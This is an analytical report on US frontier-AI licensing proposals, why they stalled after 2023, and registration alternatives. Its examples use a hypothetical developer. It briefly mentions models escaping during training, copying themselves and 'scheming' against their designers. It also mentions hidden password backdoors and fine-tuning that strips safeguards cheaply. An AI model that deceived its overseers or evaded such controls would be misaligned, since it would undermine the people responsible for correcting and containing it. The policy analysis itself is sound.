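AI changes a lot in three years. A candidate who qualified in April 2024 would have left the frontier laboratories by April 2021, nearly two years before GPT-4 came out.

The agency would have sorted AI systems into four tiers:

- Low-concern systems, at first those trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP, would have no duties.
- Medium-concern systems, at first those at or above 10²⁴ FLOP that did not belong in a higher tier, would need registration and monthly tests.
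- High-concern systems would need permits. They would have at least one capability that could pose a major security risk, or would be at or very near the frontier.
- Extremely high-concern systems would face stricter rules. The agency would have 12 months to define them and 30 months to write the requirements for deploying them.

Mowshowitz thought 10²⁴ FLOP was too low. If a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs $100 million, one of 10²⁴ costs about $1 million, which many start-ups and some universities can afford. They would not have needed permission to train, but they would have had to tell the agency beforehand who was doing the work and where, the most computation they would use, the system's purpose, and the scores they expected on benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). If a monthly test showed a score of 80 percent on any benchmark listed in the bill, the system would have counted as high-concern,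 and the developer would have had to stop training and report.

This rule would catch a small model that was unexpectedly capable. But models improve on benchmarks quickly, so within a few years a score of 80 percent might identify ordinary models instead of dangerous ones. The agency would review the thresholds for high concern by September 1 each year.

The developer of a high-concern system would have needed separate permits for hardware, training, model weights and deployment. The hardware permit would have covered one collection of machines, and a substantial addition would have required a new application. The training permit would have covered one system with features declared in advance, the weights permit possession of one set of weights, and the deployment permit one version of the model for one set of users. Existing systems would have been exempt.

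The bill therefore licensed the computing power, the training run and the model, which left few gaps but required a lot of paperwork. People could have argued for years over the word "features" alone. Mowshowitz asked Google's Gemini model what the word covered, and got the answer that a new button in a chatbot might need a new permit while a gain in the model's efficiency might not, though the efficiency gain matters more for safety.

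The bill would have given some systems a fast track through a form of less than two pages. Its examples included self-driving cars, search engines, weather forecasting, fraud detection and image generators. Mowshowitz accepted most of the list but objected that a system's purpose does not show what it can do. Jules Robins, a reader who reviewed the bill for him, argued that a program built to predict supply and demand might acquire broad abilities, because the best way to predict them is to forecast the future of much of the world. A fast track based on tested capability would be safer, but the evidence would be hard to fit in such a short form.

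### One developer's application

Suppose a company called Larkspur trains a model with 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which makes the model medium-concern. Larkspur registers its plan and tests the model each month. The model's best score on any listed benchmark is 71 percent, and Larkspur releases it without asking for permission.

Larkspur's next model will take 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. In 2024 that would put it at or near the frontier, so it is high-concern. It is a general-purpose model and does not resemble anything on the fast-track list. Larkspur therefore applies for its hardware, training and weights permits together.

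In its hardware application, Larkspur explains how it checks customers, protects its computers from hackers and keeps thieves out of the building. In its application for the weights, it explains how it will prevent theft and keep them from anyone who lacks a permit, and how dangerous they would be in the wrong hands. The training application is the hardest to write. Larkspur has to state the greatest capabilities it intends the model to have, why those are safe, and what theory it used to predict how they will develop. It needs a plan for what to do if the model departs from that prediction, which might include halting the run and telling the government. It also has to provide a compute budget, a schedule and an explanation of how it will stop the model from escaping during training.

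Officials would score these plans. They would also score Larkspur on its insurance, its system for detecting incidents, its record of forecasting capabilities, and its "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" to carry out its promises.

The agency picks three human "AI judges" at random to decide the case, with help from private technical evaluators. They have 60 days to approve the application, refuse it, ask for revisions or attach conditions, such as an outside audit, a limit on computation or compulsory insurance. The drafters allowed for the possibility that the agency would lack the staff to decide in time. Larkspur may not train without a permit, so it would presumably have to wait if the decision were late.

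Suppose the panel approves on day 60 and requires an outside audit. The run takes about 35 days on 100,000 H100 chips working at 40 percent of full speed. Larkspur then applies for its deployment permit. It must offer evidence that the model is "robustly aligned", meaning it reliably behaves as intended under plausible conditions. It must also address the risk that the model could copy itself, speed up AI research, or help with hacking or biological weapons. It needs plans to monitor the model, shut it down and keep it out of countries without adequate AI safety laws. Another 60 days for this permit bring the total to 155 days, even if Larkspur prepares every form instantly. If it had applied for the four permits one after another, the total would have been 275 days.

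Larkspur could not have known in advance whether it would succeed, because the bill listed what officials should consider but set no passing score. It left the agency to write and update the scoring rules. Mowshowitz worried about a company that spends heavily on training, collects as many points as it can and hopes they are enough. Larkspur would have spent about $120 million on computing before a second panel, perhaps with different views from the first, decided whether it could sell the result.

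He also worried that officials could use the points for reputation to keep out newcomers or people the government disliked, and he named Elon Musk as a possible victim. But he understood why the drafters wanted officials to use judgment. Clever lawyers can satisfy any fixed list of rules while defeating its purpose, so a list strict enough to stop them would have to be much harsher on everyone. A mixture of fixed rules and judgment seems better than either alone. Protection against theft could be a firm requirement, since points for good forecasting shouldn't make up for poor security, while officials would use their judgment on alignment.

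If the panel refuses, Larkspur can go to a permanent appeal board, which can review the whole case from scratch, and then to the courts. Mowshowitz thought this was backward. He argued that criminal law gives the accused several chances because convicting an innocent person is the worst mistake, but in licensing the worst mistake is approving a dangerous model. Robins noted that a second official inside the agency would have legal standing to challenge a head who was not cautious enough, which is a partial safeguard.

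Larkspur would probably have to keep its weights private, because it could not monitor or withdraw published ones, and others could train away the safeguards. The drafters told officials to weigh the benefits of open development and not to decide the matter automatically. But Mowshowitz judged that published weights could not meet five of the eight deployment criteria. He concluded that any reasonable version of these criteria would forbid publishing the weights of a high-concern model.

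This was a true license for high-concern systems. The bill had no sponsor in Congress when it appeared, according to a Politico Pro report quoted the next day in a forum post, *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). The group's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, continued to urge Congress to pass it, including in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*.

The Responsible AI Act, a milder successor, followed in April 2025. According to the Center for AI Policy (2025), it would have exempted developers who spent less than $1 billion on training. Other developers would have needed a deployment permit, which required private auditors to confirm that their safeguards were adequate. A new Frontier AI Administration would have reviewed the audits and could have demanded more safeguards before issuing a permit. Larkspur, whose training run cost $120 million, would have been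 exempt unless it trained about eight such models.

On its web page *Model Legislation* (2025), the Center for AI Policy called even this version "relatively ambitious" compared with what Congress was discussing, but also something like the minimum needed to protect humanity. The group had little time to promote the bill. Green-Lowe warned in a fundraising post that it would have to close unless it found money within 30 days, and Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Policy* reports that it stopped most of its work in 2025 for lack of funds.

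### Romney's review office

On December 19, 2024, Senator Mitt Romney, a Republican, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) with Republican Jerry Moran, Democrats Jack Reed and Maggie Hassan, and independent Angus King. The bill would have required the Commerce Department to open an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office within 180 days, led by a new under secretary with national security experience.

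The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, were either general-purpose or designed for work on biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities, and were accessible to users in the United States. The last condition is odd in a law about examining models before release, since an unreleased model has no outside users. A court would probably have read it to include models about to be released there.

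Only Congress could have changed the definition. The commerce secretary would have recommended changes at least every two years, based on what models could do. This would have kept the office from extending its own powers, but it would also have left updates to the threshold to a slow legislature.

Under the senators' bill, eight agencies, including the Energy Department and the National Security Agency, would each have lent the office at least one employee for at least a year. The under secretary could have hired up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules, and the bill authorized $50 million. That would have been a small budget for testing, but the bill left most testing to developers.

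The office would have had a year to design an evaluation of whether a model increased the risk of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threats. It could not have required tests for anything else, so a model's tendency to deceive people or escape its developer's control would have mattered only if it was relevant to one of those threats.

The office would have compared each model with a baseline, which was a person's ability to create such a threat without access to a covered frontier model. If 5 in 100 trained biologists could plan a dangerous experiment using textbooks, search engines and small models, and 12 in 100 could do it with Larkspur's new model, the increase would be 7 in 100. Larkspur could not defend itself by showing that a rival's frontier model gave the same help, because the baseline excluded that model too. But if small models below 10²⁶ operations improved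 until 10 in 100 could do it, Larkspur's increase would shrink to 2 in 100, although its model was as dangerous as before. The senators left the question of how large an increase was too large to standard scoring guides, which the office would have used to decide whether a model had enough safeguards.

Larkspur would have run the evaluation, then sent the office the results and a written notice that it wanted to deploy the model. S. 5616 made the first review optional. If the under secretary opened one, she would have had 90 days from accepting the notice to finish it, and could have asked for any further material she needed. She would have graded Larkspur's results, checked that the company had followed the other rules, and told it the outcome within five days of finishing.

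She could then have prohibited the release if she found that the model posed "insufficiently mitigated" national security risks of the listed kinds, but she would have had to explain why. Larkspur could have asked for a second review, with another 90-day limit, and could have appealed to the commerce secretary, who would also have had 90 days. With the two five-day periods for telling Larkspur the results, the process could have taken 280 days, not counting the time Larkspur spent improving the model.

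S. 5616 had no clause covering what would happen if the office failed to answer a notice. But it banned releasing a model only if the under secretary had expressly prohibited it, so Larkspur could have gone ahead without an answer. Unlike the 1938 drug law, which had a 60-day waiting period, S. 5616 had none. Read strictly, it would have let Larkspur release the model the day after sending its notice. A sensible commerce secretary would have closed this gap by using the power to set timelines for developers' duties.

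A prohibition issued after the 90-day limit might still have been valid, because the bill set no consequence for missing the limit and American courts often let an agency act after such a deadline. But the agency could not have recalled weights that had already been published.

S. 5616 would have let developers release a model unless an official objected, which made it stricter than a notification rule but short of a true license. Developers would not have needed permission to train a model, but they would have had to follow standards for protecting its weights and for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model, meaning trained it further for a special purpose, would also have counted as a developer. A hospital that fine-tuned such a model for its own doctors would have had to follow the standards, even though it would have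 had no release to report.

The bill would have required owners of large data centers to tell the office where their buildings were. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100 chips calculating with 16-bit numbers. The bill also counted integer operations and set no precision, so about 50,000 chips might have been enough with 8-bit numbers, which the H100 handles twice as fast.

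Chip sellers and cloud companies would have had to check their foreign customers. But a company organized under American law would have counted as a United States person regardless of who owned it, so a foreign buyer could have avoided the check by setting up a company in Delaware and buying through it.

The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee. The bill lapsed 15 days after Romney introduced it, because the 118th Congress ended without passing it. Romney retired from the Senate the day it lapsed, so the bill also lost its lead sponsor.

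### Hawley and Blumenthal's testing program

Hawley introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, on September 29, 2025, two years after he and Blumenthal had called for an independent licensing body. The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Developers whose systems cross a compute threshold would have to participate, Biometric Update reported in *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

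A developer would have to give the department whatever it needed for the program on request, which could include the system's code, training data, weights and details of how the developer built and trained it. Officials could learn far more from this than from the test results that Larkspur would have sent to Romney's office. They could train the model further to see whether that removed its safeguards, or look for a hidden password that changed its behavior. But each additional copy of the weights could be stolen, so the program would depend on the department's ability to guard them as carefully as its nuclear secrets.

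The duty to participate would begin when a developer takes steps to start a training run, so it would cover a company that built a powerful model only for its own use. Romney's review would have missed such a company. The department would test for failures that Romney's office could not have required developers to examine in their own right, including loss of control and "scheming", which means deceiving the people who design or operate the system. Its testers would try to get around a model's safeguards at least as skillfully as real attackers. Where feasible, outside experts would assess the model separately. Each participant would get a formal report on the risks the testers found.

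Nobody could deploy a covered system without complying with these duties. That resembles a license, but a developer complies by taking part and supplying material, and no clause requires a good result. Suppose the department finds that Larkspur's model can help an amateur make a biological weapon. The department includes this in its report and recommends precautions, but Larkspur may release the model the next day because it has cooperated fully.

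The bill therefore requires testing but does not create a true license. It could still become de facto licensing, because it sets no deadline for the tests and does not define participation. Officials might decide that a developer has not participated until the tests are finished, and then work slowly or keep asking for more documents. A company facing daily fines for violations would probably wait for a letter confirming that it had complied. The department's silence would then delay the release, the opposite of its effect under S. 5616.

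The senators left the question of real licensing for later. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the energy secretary would send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight, based on the test results, and would update it every year. In the plan, the secretary would recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, say whether these required a new agency, and propose ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

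This order makes sense because several years of testing real models with full access might show what a license applicant should have to prove. But the first plan would come too early to draw on such experience, because a program that opened on day 90 would have 270 days to recruit staff, test models and draw conclusions. Congress would also have to pass a second law before anyone could refuse a release, and dangerous models might arrive before it does.

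The Senate sent S. 2938 to the Commerce Committee, as it had Romney's bill. S. 2938 had not become law by early October 2026, but it does not lapse until the 119th Congress ends in January 2027.

### The three drafts compared

| | Model bill, 2024 | S. 5616, 2024 | S. 2938, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | A new administration | An office in the Commerce Department | A program in the Energy Department |
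| Which models | Registration from 10²⁴ FLOP; permits for models that are dangerous or near the frontier | Above 10²⁶ operations, if general-purpose or designed for the listed sensitive fields | Above a compute threshold |
| Before training | Permits for hardware, training and weights | No permission, but security and red-teaming standards | No permission, but compulsory participation |
| Before release | Deployment permit | Developer's own evaluation and a notice; the office may prohibit release | Participation, with code and weights on request |
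| Time limit | 60 days per application | 90 days, if the office opens a review | None for the tests |
| If officials do not answer | Presumably no permit, so no release | Release is lawful | Depends on what counts as participating |
| True license? | Yes, for high-concern systems | No, a review with a veto | No, compulsory testing |

The three drafts differ most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often would be. Suppose experts are evenly split on whether Larkspur's model could help a terrorist. Under the model bill, which had no sponsor, Larkspur has to persuade the panel or it gets no permit. Under S. 5616, the under secretary has to find that the model poses a risk that Larkspur has not dealt with, and a cautious lawyer might tell her that a split among experts will not support that finding. Under S. 2938, the disagreement goes into a report and Larkspur decides for itself. Malgieri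 and Pasquale wanted a developer to be refused when the evidence was too thin to settle the matter, and only the model bill would have done that.

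## Why licensing stalled in the United States after 2023

Congress passed none of these three drafts. By the time Hawley introduced the last one, in September 2025, Altman, the best-known supporter of licensing, had stopped supporting it. In 2023 he had asked senators for an agency that could grant and revoke licenses, but in May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring the government's prior approval would be "disastrous".

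### The Insight Forums and the Senate roadmap

On September 13, 2023, the day after Blumenthal's hearing on the licensing framework, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held the first of nine closed meetings on AI, called Insight Forums. He organized them with Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. More than 150 experts took part that autumn. Altman, Brad Smith, Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg attended the first forum, as did labor union and civil rights leaders.

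The four senators published their conclusions in May 2024 in a 31-page roadmap, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It neither proposed nor opposed licensing. It urged companies to test their models in detail and not to release any that failed industry standards, but it gave no official the job of checking. It also asked Senate committees to work out when the law should require an evaluation before release. After nine forums, the senators had not decided whether any test should be compulsory, let alone whether companies should need a license that depended on passing one.

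The senators were more definite about money, and wanted the government to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defense. Fechner, Shapanka and Klein noted in *Bipartisan Senate AI Roadmap Released* (2024) that the roadmap did not "even contemplate" a comprehensive AI law. IBM, which had opposed licensing models in 2023, welcomed the roadmap. Most other responses were disappointed or hostile, according to *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024).

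In the roadmap, the senators asked committees to consider when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, as the Energy Department does with nuclear weapons information. Classification would be stricter than licensing, because a company can sell a licensed model but could hardly sell a classified one. The senators raised this possibility only for extreme cases and left decisions about ordinary releases to companies.

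### A California bill without a license

While the senators were finishing their roadmap, Scott Wiener, a Democrat in the California senate, was trying to pass SB 1047, a state bill on frontier models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing to train. A developer would have to write a safety plan before training and test the finished model. It could not release the model if the model still posed an unreasonable risk of a catastrophe such as a biological attack with mass casualties. The state attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules, but no official had to approve the plan or the release.

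Wiener (2024) wrote in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* that SB 1047 required no license or permission to train or deploy a model, and that he had personally rejected requiring a license before release. A month later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also denied that the bill created a licensing regime in its official analysis, *SB 1047* (2024).

The committee's denial was less convincing than Wiener's, because its own amendments had made the bill more like a licensing law. From 2028, a developer could not have legally released a covered model without a certificate from a private outside auditor. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have accredited the auditors. The final version dropped the certificate requirement but kept yearly audits.

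Many criticisms of SB 1047 would have applied better to a licensing bill. The International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) claimed that developers would have to guarantee, before training began, that nobody could misuse their models. This rule was an optional exemption for developers who could rule out dangerous capabilities in advance, and other developers could still train a model if they took the required precautions. The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 1047 is a troubling development for AI governance* described those precautions as a nine-step process "with the Frontier Model Division", which sounds like an application for approval. The start-up funder Y Combinator warned that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Wiener (2024) replied that the bill's criminal penalty was for perjury, which requires deliberately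 lying under oath.

These attacks helped change the bill. In August Wiener removed the criminal penalties and the Frontier Model Division, according to Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024). Developers would now have to take "reasonable care", a lower standard than the "reasonable assurance" of safety in earlier versions. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) concluded that critics probably helped to remove the old standard by falsely describing it as a demand for certainty. The attorney general could seek penalties only after harm had occurred, a limit that the AI company Anthropic had asked for.

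Both houses of the legislature passed the weakened bill by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, which could give people a false sense of security about smaller models that were just as dangerous. This is a reasonable criticism of a compute threshold, and it would also apply to a license that used one. But the veto left the larger models unregulated as well.

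### The House report and a new president

A bipartisan House task force on AI published a 253-page report on December 17, 2024, with 66 findings and 89 recommendations (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024, *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*). The task force wanted existing regulators to oversee AI in their own industries, as Google had suggested in 2023. At the press conference, its members contrasted this approach with universal bureaucracies and licensing regimes (Route Fifty, 2024, *House AI Task Force recommends sector-specific regs in final report*). Jay Obernolte, the Republican co-chair, said it would be foolish to assume that Congress knew enough to pass one big AI bill and be done.

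The U.S. Chamber of Commerce said in *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024) that the findings closely matched its own position. The Center for AI Policy was polite about the report overall in *CAIP Commends the Release of the Bipartisan AI Task Force's Landmark Report*, but complained that it did not deal effectively with catastrophic risks and again asked for a new federal agency. Romney introduced his bill for a review office two days after the report came out, so some Republicans still wanted the government to be able to stop a release.

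Donald Trump became president again on January 20, 2025, and revoked President Biden's Executive Order 14110 the same day. That order had required companies to report their largest training runs, but not to get permission for them. Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which directed officials to review all government actions taken under Biden's order and undo any that stood in the way of American leadership in AI. Although there was no licensing requirement to repeal, the new order made it unlikely that the White House would support creating one. A sponsor in Congress would have needed that support to avoid a veto.

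### Altman's answer in May 2025

On May 8, 2025, Altman testified before the Senate Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz, wanted as little regulation as possible. *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reproduces the exchange. Cruz said that SB 1047 would have created a "California DMV for AI model registration" (the DMV issues driver's licenses). He also said that the bill had been "overwhelmingly defeated", although both houses of California's legislature had passed it. He then asked how much a "heavy-handed prior approval" process like Europe's would harm America in the race with China. Altman answered that it would be "disastrous".

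Altman said people would choose someone else's product if rules kept American companies from making the best one. Much of his explanation was about access to training data and building data centers, which a licensing law might not affect. When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no. He said people want to trust products, just as they board an airplane without testing it. Passengers can do that partly because the FAA certifies the airplane before it carries anyone, so his example supports the advance approval he had just rejected.

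His two positions do not quite contradict each other. In 2023 he wanted licenses only for much more capable future models, and he already feared that a careless agency would let China overtake the United States. But he condemned prior approval in general when he answered Cruz, though he could have said that he still wanted the narrow license and opposed a broader one.

Smith's change of mind was just as large but got less attention. In September 2023 he had called for a license to deploy advanced models. Now he agreed with Altman and warned against "pre-approval requirements", including those imposed by states. Microsoft had recently had to wait for data center permits. Smith said local and state permits usually took six to nine months, but a federal wetlands permit took 18 to 24 months.

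Schatz, a Democrat, said he didn't think anyone on his side was proposing "European-style" pre-approval either. The label fit poorly, since the European AI Act relies mostly on companies assessing their own systems. Because both parties rejected the idea in these terms, a senator who wanted to require licenses for a handful of models would first have had to explain how that differed from the European system.

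Altman's reasons for changing his mind are uncertain. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) linked the change to the new administration and to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap and capable model had alarmed American rivals in January. TheZvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* guessed that he was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. OpenAI also had more to lose from a delay by then. ChatGPT had over 500 million weekly users, according to Altman, and the company needed the government's goodwill for its part in a $500 billion plan to build data centers.

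### Attempts to block state laws

Two weeks after the hearing, the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. States could not have enforced a licensing requirement during that time, and Congress offered no federal license instead. Senators tried to save the ban by tying it to federal broadband funding, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

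Companies that wanted freedom from state rules lost the vote, but senators were not voting for licensing. Many wanted to protect state laws on matters such as child safety and fake images. In December, supporters of preemption (overriding state law with federal law) tried to add it to the annual defense bill and failed again. Trump then signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Over the previous two years, some senators had asked how Washington should license AI, but the main argument was now about whether states could regulate it at all.

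### Doubts about the test, and a slow Congress

The best-documented reason for the stall is that legislators did not know what developers should have to prove about a model. The Senate roadmap called for better tests before any requirement to use them, and suggested looking for substitutes where tests could not measure a capability directly. Obernolte's remark expressed the same doubt, which opponents of SB 1047 also raised. Chris Lengerich of Context Fund, which opposed the bill, asked in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* how a developer could know what an unknown judge and jury would think of its forecast ten years later. These doubts do not explain why Congress failed to pass even the compulsory testing that Hawley and Blumenthal later proposed.

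Licensing stalled partly because Congress was passing very little AI legislation of any kind. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, complained at the May 2025 hearing that seven AI bills had cleared the committee the year before but gone no further. They included bills on technical standards, scholarships and small businesses, none of which was as controversial as licensing. If those could not pass, licensing probably would have failed even without organized opposition.

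According to the roadmap, AI did not fit neatly within any one committee's responsibilities. This was a particular problem for Blumenthal and Hawley, who had developed their framework in a Judiciary subcommittee. The Senate sent their 2025 bill to the Commerce Committee, where Cruz could decide whether it got a hearing. Divided control of Congress is a weaker explanation. Democrats controlled the Senate and Republicans the House until January 2025, but licensing did no better once Republicans controlled both.

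### Open models, start-ups and the largest companies

Developers who publish their weights had the most to lose from licensing. Brookings reported that people could remove the safeguards from the leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a careful official would hesitate to license a dangerous open model. Brooks (2024), in *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*, argued for open models on behalf of Stability AI, which publishes image models. He warned that a bill aimed at the largest companies could hurt independent researchers and small businesses.

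In an open letter quoted by Fortune (2024), the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that SB 1047 would discourage investment and open development. The campaign against the bill led Wiener to limit the shutdown rule to models that a developer still controlled and to exempt anyone who spent less than $10 million on adapting an existing model. The campaign's effect on Congress is harder to trace, although Obernolte said that fear among investors was one reason for the House report's approach. Some civil-liberties advocates objected that requiring permission to publish a model resembles requiring permission to speak, but none of the main amendments to SB 1047 addressed this objection.

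Opponents also said that regulation would protect the biggest companies. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, from the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, quoted one opponent who called the bill a play for regulatory capture. This is a strong argument against a license. Suppose an application costs $10 million. That would add 10 percent to the cost of a $100 million training run, but only 1 percent to the cost of a $1 billion run. If approval takes six months, an established company can keep selling its older models while it waits, but a new company may have nothing to sell.

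Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* replied that the largest technology companies opposed SB 1047, and that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator owned stakes in OpenAI. Meta and Google had written to legislators against the bill, and OpenAI preferred federal rules. These facts make it hard to believe that the big companies were behind SB 1047, or that its critics cared only about small companies. A license could still harm competition, since a company may oppose a rule that costs it money even if the rule hurts its rivals more.

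Altman's reversal also weakens the claim that OpenAI wanted licenses mainly to keep out competitors. OpenAI had more serious competitors in 2025 than in 2023, so if that were its main motive, it should have wanted licenses more. A lower fee for new companies and a firm deadline for decisions would reduce the harm licensing does to competition, but not remove it.

### Money, China and the lack of a disaster

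Lobbying grew quickly as support for licensing fell. In federal disclosures, OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta spent about $24 million on lobbying in 2024, across all subjects. These figures show which companies could afford to lobby, but not what their lobbyists asked for or whether any legislator changed position as a result. Anthropic's success in limiting the California attorney general's powers is better evidence of influence, though Anthropic supported some regulation.

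The largest sum of political money came too late to have caused the stall. Leading the Future, a political fund that favors light regulation, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. By then the roadmap was more than a year old, and Altman had already testified against pre-approval. The fund's backers included Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, who had called with Altman in 2023 for an international AI authority. The fund might still have made candidates more cautious in the 2026 elections.

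Competition with China dominated the 2025 hearing and probably influenced what Altman and Smith said there, since Cruz's question centered on it. It explains less of what happened in 2024, because the roadmap and the House report both came before DeepSeek's breakthrough. Someone worried about China could also still support licensing. In 2023 Matheny wanted licenses partly so that the government could make companies protect their models from theft.

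The lack of a disaster is harder to assess, because nobody can know what law an accident would have produced, but legislators did give it as a reason. In an August 2024 letter to Wiener, House Science Committee Democrats called the dangers in SB 1047 "hypothetical" and said there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Wiener had conceded that existing models could not cause the harms in his bill, and that the next generation probably could not either. Supporters of AI licensing had no event comparable to the poisonings that had led to stricter drug laws. When licensing returned in 2026, Trump was still president and the race with China continued, so neither can have been an absolute barrier.

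## Registration, notification and licensed auditors as lighter alternatives

Licensing stalled in Congress, but the White House, the European Union, California and New York adopted rules that required AI developers to report on their models without needing permission. Some supporters saw such rules as a way to learn about frontier AI before deciding whether to license it. How close a rule comes to a license depends on what officials learn from it and what they can do about any problems it reveals.

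### A national list of models

In July 2023, two months after Altman asked senators for licenses, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) argued for registration as the first step. Governments knew only what companies chose to disclose, so they could not tell who was building more powerful models or who might get access to them. Under the proposal, developers of models at about GPT-4's level or slightly above would confidentially describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would keep the weights and data files. A secure office in the Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security Department could run the registry at first, perhaps under existing law.

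It would be illegal to deploy an unregistered model or use its services, so customers could ask a developer for proof of registration. This would strengthen enforcement, because a rich company might be willing to pay a fine but could not easily do without all its law-abiding customers.

This is registration rather than licensing, because a developer could go ahead once it had filed. But the penalties for "inadequate or deceptive disclosures" would include de-registration, after which nobody could lawfully use the model. It is fairly easy to say when a disclosure is deceptive, but Hadfield and colleagues gave no test for adequacy. An official who can call a description of a model's capabilities inadequate has something close to the power to revoke a license. Hadfield and colleagues wanted registration to prepare the way for licensing where the public saw a need for it, such as for models that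 manage the power grid.

A longer report written with Cuéllar and O'Reilly, *AI Model Registries* (2024), developed the idea into a plan for national databases of frontier models. Cuéllar also co-wrote a much more skeptical law review article with ten others. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence et al., 2024) asked whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing could work in practice.

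Under a registration scheme, officials might not check what developers tell them. American law requires sponsors of clinical trials to report their results to a federal database, and allows fines of thousands of dollars a day for late reports. In one sample of trials, almost 55 percent broke the reporting rules, yet health officials avoided punishing anyone. Checking a statement about an AI model would be harder, since it might require a thorough audit that the registry would lack the power and staff to carry out.

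Guha and colleagues also expected developers to design around the rules. When the United States restricted exports of fast chips, Nvidia made slower ones that fell just below the limit. A developer could similarly adjust a model to fail the tests that trigger registration while keeping its abilities. They also worried about the number of models, since Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, already held more than 120,000.

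The worry about the number of models applies to a registry of all models, but hardly to one limited to the largest, which only a few companies can afford to train. The difficulty of checking is a more serious problem. The article's other main objection was that a registry might target the wrong thing. Its appendix compared ChatGPT with Wikipedia and found that both gave similar pointers on starting a pandemic, so restricting dangerous biological materials might do more good. That comparison is weak evidence about later models, and a government could both restrict the materials and keep a registry.

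The article also found that hedge funds misreported less after they had to register. An official who receives three accident reports needs a registry to tell whether they concern the same model. Developers could also register their safety tests before running them, as drug companies do with trials. This would make bad results harder to hide.

Guha and colleagues noted that some registration systems work as licensing systems. American pesticide makers must "register" a product, but the Environmental Protection Agency weighs its costs and benefits before approving it. In *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023), a Stanford HAI policy brief on their article, they warned that setting up a licensing agency, with eligibility rules and standards for testing models before sale, would take months if not years. If a registry became a licensing system without that preparation, regulators could refuse a model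 but would have no sound basis for doing so.

### From notice to preapproval

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, described how a government could move toward licensing in steps, starting from duties that already existed in the United States. A company would first notify the government of a planned frontier training run. As models grew more dangerous, it would also have to submit a risk assessment, perhaps a safety case reviewed by outside experts. Eventually a regulator might have to approve the run, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biology experiments.

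He proposed a similar sequence for release. Companies would first share their own safety tests, then independent bodies would test the models, and finally a regulator would decide whether to authorize deployment. If the evidence was too weak, the regulator could ask for more tests, further training or stronger safeguards.

The steps matter for security, for example, because a company that only has to describe its defenses against theft can truthfully describe poor ones. Belfield reported that no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by RAND, the one meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Under his plan, security rules would become stricter over time, and a company that refused to comply could lose access to large quantities of advanced chips.

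Belfield also suggested a way to look for undeclared training runs. An auditor could send a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips in a data center, and a chip that failed to return the answer in time might be busy with such a run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use but not what it was calculating, which would protect trade secrets. The test would not show whether a developer had described its model honestly.

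Belfield's plan, like others that monitor computing power, would be less effective if the best models no longer needed enormous data centers. He expected governments to keep moving up the steps, but the United States dropped the first one four months after the date on his paper.

### Reports to Washington under Biden's order

That first step was a reporting duty in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. He based the duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defense. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if they were trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Companies also had to report computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second.

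A company had to tell the Commerce Department about its current and planned training runs, who held the weights, how it protected them, and how the model performed in red-team tests. Those tests included whether the model made it easier to create biological weapons and whether it could copy itself. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports on activities planned for the next six months. It had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

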